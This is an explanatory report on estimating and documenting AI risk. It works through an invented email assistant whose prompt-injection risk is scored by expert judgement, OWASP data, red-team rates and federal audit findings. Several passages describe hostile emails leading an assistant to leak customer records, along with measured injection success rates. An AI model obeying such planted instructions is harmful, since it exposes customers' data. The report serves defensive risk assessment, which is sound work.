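Expert judgement can take account of facts that no database contains, such as a plan to print the assistant's email address on every invoice. For a new system, there may be little else to base an estimate on. But it is easy to do badly, because people's estimates tend to move towards the first figure mentioned in a meeting. The company should ask each person separately for a range before any discussion, and keep the answers to compare with what happens later.

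Incident counts can be used to check the estimates of experts who worry most about the attack they read about most recently. But these counts, like the ATLAS case studies, don't show how many similar systems were unharmed.

Testing is the only one of these sources specific to this assistant. A red team can measure how often a hostile email works, but not how many such emails outsiders will send or what a breach would cost.

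The three sources therefore suit different parts of the estimate. Before using them that way, it helps to see what OWASP found when it compared expert judgement with incident counts.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Earlier editions of the LLM Top 10 relied only on practitioners' judgement. ReversingLabs reports that for the 2026 edition, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders chose these weights because they see the list as a consensus product and don't think one noisy year of data should override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

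The weights can change which risk ranks higher. Suppose each risk gets one score out of 10 for votes and another for incidents (the scores here are invented). If votes count for 75% and incidents for 25%, a risk with 10 for votes and 0 for incidents gets 7.5 overall, while a risk with 6 for votes and 10 for incidents gets 7. With equal weights, the first risk would get 5 and the second would get 8.

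Prompt injection came top of the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. According to Invicti, voters put misinformation near the bottom although it ranked near the top on incidents, the widest gap on the list. It still rose only from ninth place to seventh.

The vote and the data agreed much better on Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity argues that companies can use the agreement on excessive agency to decide where to start. That supports the plan for R-12, which relies mainly on restricting what the assistant can open and where it can send replies.

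### Whether good defences explain the low count

OWASP attributes the missing prompt injections to a "defense effect". It argues that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This is plausible, since a serious risk can produce few losses when teams guard against it well.

But anyone could make the same argument about any risk with few incidents. To support it, OWASP would need figures for the attacks that defences stopped. The explanation also seems to conflict with Steve Wilson's comment to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be true if many injections succeed but controls around the model, such as limited permissions, keep them from causing harm, so nobody reports them.

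At least three other explanations would produce the same low count:

- **Under-reporting.** A customer who receives a wrong answer can see it and complain about it. A leak through an injection is easier to miss or to keep quiet about. This could also help to explain why misinformation is so prominent in the record.
- **Sorting.** When a hostile email makes an assistant leak a record, the public report may describe only the leak. A classifier could reasonably file it under Sensitive Information Disclosure. The 1,075 records with too little detail to sort, about 14% of the total, may also include injections that nobody diagnosed.
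- **Few attacks.** Criminals may simply have easier ways to steal data. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security company's guide, describes exploitation in live systems as "increasingly rare", although it too gives most of the credit to prevention.

Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely used products, so an injection against one company's own email assistant would be unlikely to appear in them. Incident counts also depend on how records are merged. The *genai-incidents* dataset on PyPI, a public library of Python software, merges records from several sources, removes duplicates and keeps a history of the identifiers that have disappeared through merging. Its total can therefore fall without any change in the number of attacks.

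The published figures don't show how much each of these explanations contributes, though all of them probably do. Under-reporting seems the hardest to dismiss because it needs no assumption about how good anyone's defences are. If other companies have few incidents because their defences are strong, their low rate doesn't apply to the invented company, whose controls aren't in place yet.

A company can use the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications to decide which risks to examine first, but a risk's rank doesn't provide a value for the register's likelihood column. The ranking would stay the same if every kind of attack doubled next year, and it doesn't show how much more common the first risk is than the second. Voters may also have ranked prompt injection (LLM01) first partly because of the damage it can do.

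### What measured success rates can and can't tell a company

Some AI developers publish measured success rates for prompt injection in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) shows how much these rates depend on the test conditions. The tests used an automated attacker that adapted its attempts to the model.

| What the model was doing | Extra safeguards | One attempt | Within 200 attempts |
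|---|---|---|---|
| Working in a restricted coding environment | No | 0% | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, with extended thinking | No | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, with extended thinking | Yes | Lower | 57.1% |

All three rows use the same model. "Extended thinking" means the model reasoned at length before acting. The last column shows how often the attacker succeeded at least once in up to 200 tries.

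The two columns can't be converted into each other with simple probability. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would be practically certain to succeed. The measured 78.6% is lower because the attempts weren't independent. Some scenarios were easy to attack, while in others every attempt failed. The earlier calculation of repeated attempts against a filter has the same limitation, because it also assumes independence.

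None of these rates applies directly to the email assistant, which may use another model and certainly has different tools, instructions and text to read. The tests may also define success differently, since a tester might count any response that obeys the hostile text, whereas R-12 concerns the disclosure of a record. The attackers also differ. An outsider who sends one copied instruction is less dangerous than a program that learns from 200 failures, and a determined criminal with a new method could be more dangerous than either.

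With 200 hostile emails a year, a 17.8% success rate would mean about 36 successes and a 0% rate would mean none, so an estimate based on the wrong rate could be off by that much. The published figures are still useful for checking whether an estimate is too optimistic. If the company's own test found no successes, the computer-use results would be a good reason to ask whether the testers had tried hard enough.

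Suppose the red team sends the assistant 400 varied hostile emails and eight of them work, a rate of 2%. Chance alone makes that figure uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9% to 3.9%. If none of the 400 had worked, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. Both calculations assume that real attackers' emails resemble the testers', and that assumption is the weakest part of the inference.

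### The five-by-five matrix

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of percentages. They score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each, then multiply the scores. The product determines the colour of the cell and often the priority of the risk. The bands below are invented but typical.

| Score | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 5% to under 20% | $10,000 to under $100,000 |
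| 3 | 20% to under 50% | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 | 50% to under 80% | $1 million to under $5 million |
| 5 | 80% or more | $5 million or more |

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) is the best-known critique of this method. The main problem is that the scores are labels for bands, so multiplying them doesn't give a quantity of anything. Two risks show what can happen:

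| Risk | Matrix score | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing $10 million | 2 × 5 = 10 | $1 million |
| 60% chance of losing $500,000 | 4 × 3 = 12 | $300,000 |

The matrix ranks the second risk above the first, although its average loss is less than a third as large. Many people would consider this ranking even worse than the averages suggest, because a $10 million loss from the first risk could close the company.

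Wide bands can give very different risks the same score. A 21% chance of losing $110,000 and a 49% chance of losing $900,000 both score 3 × 3 = 9, but their average losses are about $23,000 and $441,000. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, under 10% in his example. He also found that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

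Matrices are practical because they are quick to use. A team with 150 possible risks can't run a red team exercise for each, but it can score them all in an afternoon. Even if the bands are crude, a risk that scores 1 × 1 almost certainly matters less than one that scores 5 × 5. Discussing the scores can also reveal that the developers and the customer service team have different events in mind. Cox himself recommended using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements built into them, rather than banning them completely.

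This is a reasonable argument for using the matrix to filter risks, but not for using it to rank those that remain. The company could use it to set aside the obviously minor risks, then estimate how often the others would occur and how many dollars they would cost. Any risk with an impact of 5 should get this second estimate whatever its total, because multiplying by a low likelihood can give a potential disaster a low score.

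### An estimate for the email assistant

The estimate for R-12 follows the attack from its arrival to its cost. All the figures are invented.

1. **Attempts: 200 a year.** The company searches past mail for hidden instructions and scales up the result. This is a count, and it misses any hostile email that the search didn't recognise.
2. **Success: 2%.** The rate comes from the red team's 400 test emails. Success here means that the assistant tries to follow the hostile instruction.
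3. **Successes that lead to harm: 10%.** Most fail at a later step, for example because the outsider doesn't name a real customer. This is a judgement by the developers and the security team.
4. **Cost of each harmful event: $50,000.** The finance and legal teams estimate $15,000 for the investigation, $20,000 for legal work, $5,000 for compensation and $10,000 in lost business.

Multiplying them gives the average yearly loss:

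200 × 0.02 × 0.10 × $50,000 = $20,000

The controls on account access (AC-06) and outgoing mail (AC-04) reduce the third figure. The assistant may try to follow the instructions in as many hostile emails as before, but it can rarely carry them out. If the controls cut the figure from 10% to 1%, the average loss falls to $2,000.

| | Before the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful injections a year | 4 | 4 |
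| Harmful events a year | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | About 33% | About 4% |
| Average yearly loss | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The third row assumes that harmful events occur independently. The company should multiply the cost by the number of events, 0.4, not by the 33% chance of at least one. Using the 33% would give only about $16,500 because it ignores years with several breaches. The register's likelihood column can show the 33% as long as the entry also includes the 0.4.

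The controls take 15 days of developers' time, which costs $12,000 at an invented rate of $800 a day. The $18,000 yearly saving would cover that in eight months. A filter alone, if it halved the success rate to 1%, would leave an expected loss of $10,000 a year.

On the matrix above, R-12 scores 3 × 2 = 6 before the controls and 1 × 2 = 2 after them, so the score falls by only two-thirds although the risk falls by 90%.

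The dollar figure covers the company's costs but only part of the customer's losses, since someone who loses savings to fraud may never recover them all. The women's refuge in the earlier example can't sensibly put a price on a disclosed address, so it should record the harm in words and set a limit that no saving can offset. The invented company's risk tolerance is also such a limit, so an average of $20,000 a year doesn't make the current permissions acceptable, however small that is compared with the company's revenue. After the controls are in place, the limit works as a design rule that the software must enforce. The remaining 1% covers the residual risks already in the entry.

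The company should also read its insurance policy before subtracting a payment from the $50,000. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using what insurers say publicly about their cover. It notes that a claim under an ordinary cyber policy could depend on whether a prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". For systems with the "lethal trifecta", which the email assistant has, it concludes that controls should come before coverage. An insurer needs to be able to assess how likely and how severe a loss is, as the company does for R-12.

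### How ranges change the answer

A single figure of $20,000 looks more certain than it is. The team can replace each input with a range that it is 90% sure contains the true value:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Successes that lead to harm | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Cost of each harmful event | $10,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

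The range for the success rate is wider than the test's statistical interval because real attackers may be better or worse than the red team.

Multiplying all the low values gives $125 a year, and multiplying all the high values gives $3.2 million. Those extremes are misleading, because the four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each input, multiplying them, and repeating the process thousands of times.

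If the inputs are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with a long tail of high values), the average yearly loss has a 90% range of about $1,400 to $277,000. Half of the results are below $20,000, but the mean is about $72,000 because a few combinations of inputs produce very large losses. The original calculation therefore estimated the median reasonably well but the expected loss poorly.

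Whether this matters depends on the decision. If the controls remove nine-tenths of the loss, they save more than their $12,000 cost within a year in about 60% of the simulated cases. The mean saving is roughly $65,000, so they would be easy to approve on either measure. Spending $50,000 a year on employees to check every reply would be much harder to judge, because the median saving is below that cost while the mean is above it.

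The range also shows where better information would help. Cost is the widest input, with a factor of 25 between low and high, so time with the legal team may be more useful than another round of tests. The number of attempts would probably take less work to estimate better. If better logging narrowed it to between 150 and 270 a year, the overall range would shrink to about $2,100 to $190,000.

These figures don't predict next year's cost. With an average of 0.4 harmful events a year, about two years in three would pass without one. A year without a harmful event is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was too high, and the risk owner, Helen Marsh, shouldn't lower it for that reason alone.

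### AIVSS and other scoring systems

OWASP has its own scoring method, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which Invicti lists among the nine frameworks in the LLM Top 10's appendix. AIVSS builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate the severity of ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

Version 0.5 of AIVSS, from 2025, adds a second score for the agent. The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features, such as autonomy, use of tools and memory, and adds them up. The formula is:

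AIVSS = (CVSS score + agent score) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

The multiplier is highest when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Suppose the email assistant's open access to accounts has a CVSS score of 8, and the agent score is 4 because the assistant has tools but no memory or other agents to work with. With a multiplier of 1, the AIVSS score is the average of the two, which is 6. That is lower than the CVSS score, even though acting through an agent hardly makes the flaw safer. The company should therefore compare AIVSS scores only with one another, and record the AIVSS version, because a different formula would give the same flaw a different score.

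AIVSS and the dollar estimate serve different purposes. A developer with 30 flaws to fix can score them all with AIVSS without knowing how many hostile emails arrive or what a breach costs. But the AIVSS score would still be 6 if the company received 20,000 hostile emails a year instead of 200, and an executive can't compare that score with the $12,000 cost of the controls. The score therefore belongs in the risk detail record, not in the likelihood or impact column.

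CORTEX, the scoring framework by Muhammad and colleagues, sorts failures into 29 groups, based on more than 1,200 recorded incidents. It combines likelihood and impact through a formula that gives severe losses extra weight, because one $10 million loss can be worse for a company than a hundred losses of $100,000, even though both add the same amount to the average yearly loss. CORTEX then adjusts the result for factors including the system's context, governance and technical exposure, and uses simulation to show how much the score could vary.

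The extra detail makes the composite score harder to interpret, because a high score could come from frequent attacks, a severe loss or weak governance, and these need different responses. The recorded incidents also have the same reporting gaps as OWASP's. For R-12, the company can use the simulation and the extra weight for severe losses but keep the four inputs visible, so that anyone who doubts the $20,000 figure can see which input to challenge.

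## Whether a documented risk changes what an organisation does

R-12, the register entry for the hostile email, now has a likelihood and an impact, but the email assistant can still open every customer's account until a developer changes the code. People who work on AI risk disagree about how much a written entry helps to get such changes made.

### The case for writing risks down and the case against

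Supporters of registers argue that filling in the columns forces people to make decisions. Somebody has to choose between mitigating a risk and avoiding it, an owner has to agree to be named, and an auditor can later see who knew what and when. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) is an example of what happens without records. It published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026, although the requirements had been in development since 2020. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, SBA officials couldn't work out why it had taken so long, citing missing documentation and turnover among the staff responsible.

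Sceptics reply that an organisation can document a risk without reducing it at all. McClellan, in *AI security frameworks compared*, argues that an organisation can have a finished AI inventory and a documented risk register while its agents make uncontrolled calls to live databases. McClellan works for Speakeasy, which sells software for controlling such calls and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but R-12 is already an example of the problem.

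A register could make action more likely without guaranteeing it, so both sides can be right. The best available evidence comes from audits of the US government, which has for several years required its agencies to document AI risks.

### Seventeen federal risk assessments

In October 2023 an executive order gave nine agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared all 17 resulting assessments, which covered 16 sectors and one subsector, with six steps taken from federal guidance.

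| Step | Assessments that completed it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identify mitigation strategies | 16 |
| Link the strategies to the risks | 0 |

Sixteen assessments partly identified risks, but only one gave a likelihood. None measured both the probability of an event and the magnitude of the harm. Seven made some attempt to link mitigation strategies to risks, and ten made none. An executive could learn from them where a sector used AI and what controls existed, but not which risk to deal with first or which control would reduce it.

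The agencies blamed the short deadline and the lack of historical data. GAO also found fault with the template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which most agencies said they had followed. The agencies left out likelihood, the level of risk and the links between risks and mitigations, none of which the template covered. This suggests that the columns in a template matter a good deal, since people tend to fill in the fields they are given. Guidance was still a problem elsewhere in October 2026, when *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reported that the state had unclear rules and no guidance on assessing AI risk.

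DHS improved its template in August 2024, agreed with GAO that gaps remained, and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025, which it has not delivered. DHS says another executive order, from March 2025, paused work on the sector assessments during a policy review. In July 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with completion expected on 31 March 2027. Like a good register entry, the recommendation has a clearly defined problem, an owner and a due date, but the date has slipped by two years.

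GAO examined what the assessments contained, not whether any water or power system became safer. The assessments were also first attempts, and likelihood is harder to estimate for a whole sector than for one email assistant.

### When the rule is to comply or stop

The supporters' strongest evidence is a deadline set by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to every "high-impact" AI use or end that use. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and operator training. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or safety.

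FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every AI use that fell short. The State Department retired a high-impact pilot. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment.

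Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the safeguards. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Copilot tools.

Agencies had begun relabelling AI uses before the deadline. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) matched entries for the same uses across three annual releases of the federal inventory. Of 272 uses in the riskiest categories in 2024, 44 were no longer classed as high-impact in 2025. Agencies moved 28 of these straight to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18. They moved the other 16 to a category for uses they had presumed high-impact but decided were not. That category required a written reason, but the Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of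 its entries there.

Some of these changes may be correct. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an AI system is a principal basis for a decision. But if no reason is given for a change, a reader can't distinguish a corrected mistake from an attempt to avoid the safeguards.

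The inventory alone probably didn't cause the retirements and pauses, since agencies had listed AI uses for years without the same pressure to stop any. But the rule needed a list to apply to. For a company, this supports keeping a register and setting a consequence for missing its deadlines.

### Systems missing from the inventory

A risk register can't help manage the risks of an AI system that nobody has listed, even if its entries are free of copied headings, outdated framework codes and falsely precise scores. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), by the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General (USDA OIG), covers 82 AI uses in operation. The inspectors couldn't verify that the list was complete, because the department compiles it by asking staff once a year to report their own uses.

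The IRS, the US tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in its inventory in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies others that were missing, including tools that criminal investigators use to gather online information and the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials said they hadn't known that the ID.me service involved AI. A tool for spotting possible insider threats went unlisted for more than two years after work on it began. The amount of AI to track is also growing. Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reports hundreds of AI uses at the IRS, some with risks that nobody has yet assessed.

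An inventory that depends entirely on people volunteering information is a warning sign, and the remedy is to check it against a source that doesn't. USDA plans to use a checklist for every technology purchase to confirm that any AI use is in the inventory. An IRS official tested keyword searches of contracts and thought them feasible, although contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI. The invented company could also list every software login that can open customer accounts and find out what each one belongs to.

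### Entries with no owner or deadline

At least 10% of the entries in the IRS inventory didn't name all the business units involved, and nearly 10% lacked the system's status or life cycle stage. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the same problem beyond the IRS, writing that applications built on language models routinely have no named person accountable for them.

An entry can also seem to have an owner without recording what that person did. Das and colleagues found that in many Justice Department entries, the answer to every question about safeguards was that "the case owner relied on DOJ AI governance practices". That answer doesn't show who had to do what next.

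In March 2026, USDA had several improvements under way, including a guide to AI controls and a contract for outside testing, but none had a final date. After the inspector general made four recommendations, the department set completion dates for all of them between June and December 2026. An outside audit can evidently get an organisation to commit to dates. But as the DHS guidance shows, a date can pass without anything happening, so the register entry should also state what the company will switch off if the work is late.

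### Controls that nobody has tested

Auditors often find documented controls with no recorded result. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its updated inventory listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 44.9% of these uses, but almost all of the blanks came from VA, so the figure reflects one agency's reporting more than a general habit.

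A response column that lists controls but no test date is a sign that documenting the risk may not have changed what the organisation does. To test R-12's account limit (AC-06), a tester sends an email from one dummy customer's address and makes the lookup tool request another dummy customer's account. The tool should refuse every time, whatever the model does. To test the outgoing mail limit (AC-04), the tester supplies a different reply address and checks where the message goes. The entry should record the date and results of each test.

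### Risk accepted by someone without authority

Before a federal information system goes into use, a senior official is supposed to sign an authorisation to operate, which includes accepting the remaining risk. USDA OIG found that 73 of the 82 AI uses had started operating without one. The department therefore took on the risk without approval from anyone entitled to accept it, though the systems were not necessarily insecure. USDA had met the requirements to appoint a chief AI officer, write a compliance plan, release a strategy and publish an inventory, but not the requirement to put risk management practices in place for high-impact AI. The inspectors concluded that it had prioritised adopting AI over controlling it.

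Organisations can also leave responsibility for a risk to users. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* covers two general chat tools that VA staff could use for work involving patient information. VA didn't class either as high-impact, and its leaders compared them to search engines and emphasised individual users' responsibility. VA did class a specialised note-taking tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact, which triggered requirements for testing and human oversight. The people who chose the label were in effect deciding how much risk clinicians and patients would carry. FedScoop reports that VA's AI leaders had put quick access to the chat tools ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical".

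To prevent this, the company should write down who may accept which risks, and require a name, a reason and an expiry date for each acceptance. It should treat lowering a risk's rating the same way, because that can also remove a safeguard. The Department of Energy did something similar when its chief AI officer waived an independent review of one tool and reported the waiver to OMB.

### No review after an incident or a model change

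People can't review a risk register entry in response to an incident they haven't heard about. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the Office of Inspector General found no AI-specific way to report safety events linked to AI-generated documentation. A doctor who noticed a wrong dose in an AI-written note could correct it, and the people responsible for the tool might never find out.

Organisations can just as easily miss changes in how a system is used. The IRS built an AI system to select tax returns for audit as part of its research, and two other business units later used it to choose audits for suspected noncompliance. The IRS kept all three uses in a single inventory entry. GAO thought they needed separate entries because the risks could differ, while IRS officials argued that the goal was similar. GAO has the better argument, since a selection error in a research sample has different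 consequences from one that singles out a taxpayer for suspicion. The IRS also suspended its quality reviews of the inventory in early 2025, after staff cuts.

Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the language model system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. A model version or permission newer than the last review date is therefore a sign that the entry is out of date. R-12 already calls for new test emails when the supplier changes the model. The company can enforce this by setting its deployment software to block a new version until the red team has recorded a result. To catch changes the supplier makes without a new version number, the company would have to rerun a small set of test emails on a schedule. It can also add a question to its incident form about whether AI was involved.

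### Five checks on the email assistant's entry

Each failure can be rewritten as a yes-or-no question. Someone other than Helen Marsh, the risk owner, should answer these questions, and should refer to something they have seen themselves for each "yes".

| Check | R-12 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system in the inventory, with its real permissions? | Yes | AI-03, checked against the assistant's login |
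| Does the entry have one owner and a date for the work? | Yes | Helen Marsh, 29 January 2027 |
| Has someone tested the controls and recorded the result? | No | The red team tested the assistant, but the controls don't exist yet |
| Has someone with the authority to do so accepted the risk as it is today? | No | The risk exceeds the company's tolerance, and nobody has approved an exception |
| Has someone reviewed the entry since the last incident or model change? | Yes | The team wrote it on 4 December 2026, and neither has happened since |

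The third check can wait for the developers, but the fourth can't. If the assistant runs unchanged for the eight weeks until 29 January, the earlier estimate of 0.4 harmful events a year implies about a 6% chance of at least one. Marsh can remove nearly all of that risk by turning off the account lookup today, though customers would wait longer for answers. If the company prefers to keep the lookup on, whoever set the risk tolerance should sign an exception that ends on 29 January, so that accepting the risk is an explicit decision.

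### What would settle the question

None of these studies compares organisations that keep a register with organisations that don't. The auditors measured agencies against requirements, which shows what was missing but not what would have happened without the paperwork. Das and colleagues worked from what agencies published, so a blank may mean nobody did the work or nobody reported it. In July, HHS OIG (2026) announced an audit of AI governance at the US health department that will also measure compliance with requirements.

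There is less evidence about private companies. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that only 27% actually are. The size of that gap depends heavily on who defines "audit-ready", and being ready for an audit is different from having safe permissions.

Simply comparing companies with and without risk registers would be misleading, because those with registers probably have larger security teams, which would make them safer even without a register. They may also detect more incidents, which would make them look less safe.

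A randomised trial would avoid both problems. Researchers would scan the permissions of AI agents run by a few hundred teams and tell every team about one permission its agent didn't need. Half the teams, chosen at random, would start a register with owners, deadlines and the five checks. The others would carry on as before and get the register a year later. After 90 days the researchers would scan again and count how many of those permissions remained. They should take this count from the systems themselves, not from the registers, because the trial is testing whether the registers work.

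If teams without a register kept 60% of the permissions and teams with one kept 40%, the trial would need roughly 100 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many, but the US government reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025. A third group with a register but no deadlines or checks would show whether writing the risk down has an effect by itself.

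A company could look for evidence that its risk register changes what it does by comparing the date of each entry with the date when a developer fixed the problem. If most fixes came before the entries, the register has mainly been recording work people were already doing. If the fixes cluster just before deadlines, the deadlines are probably having an effect.
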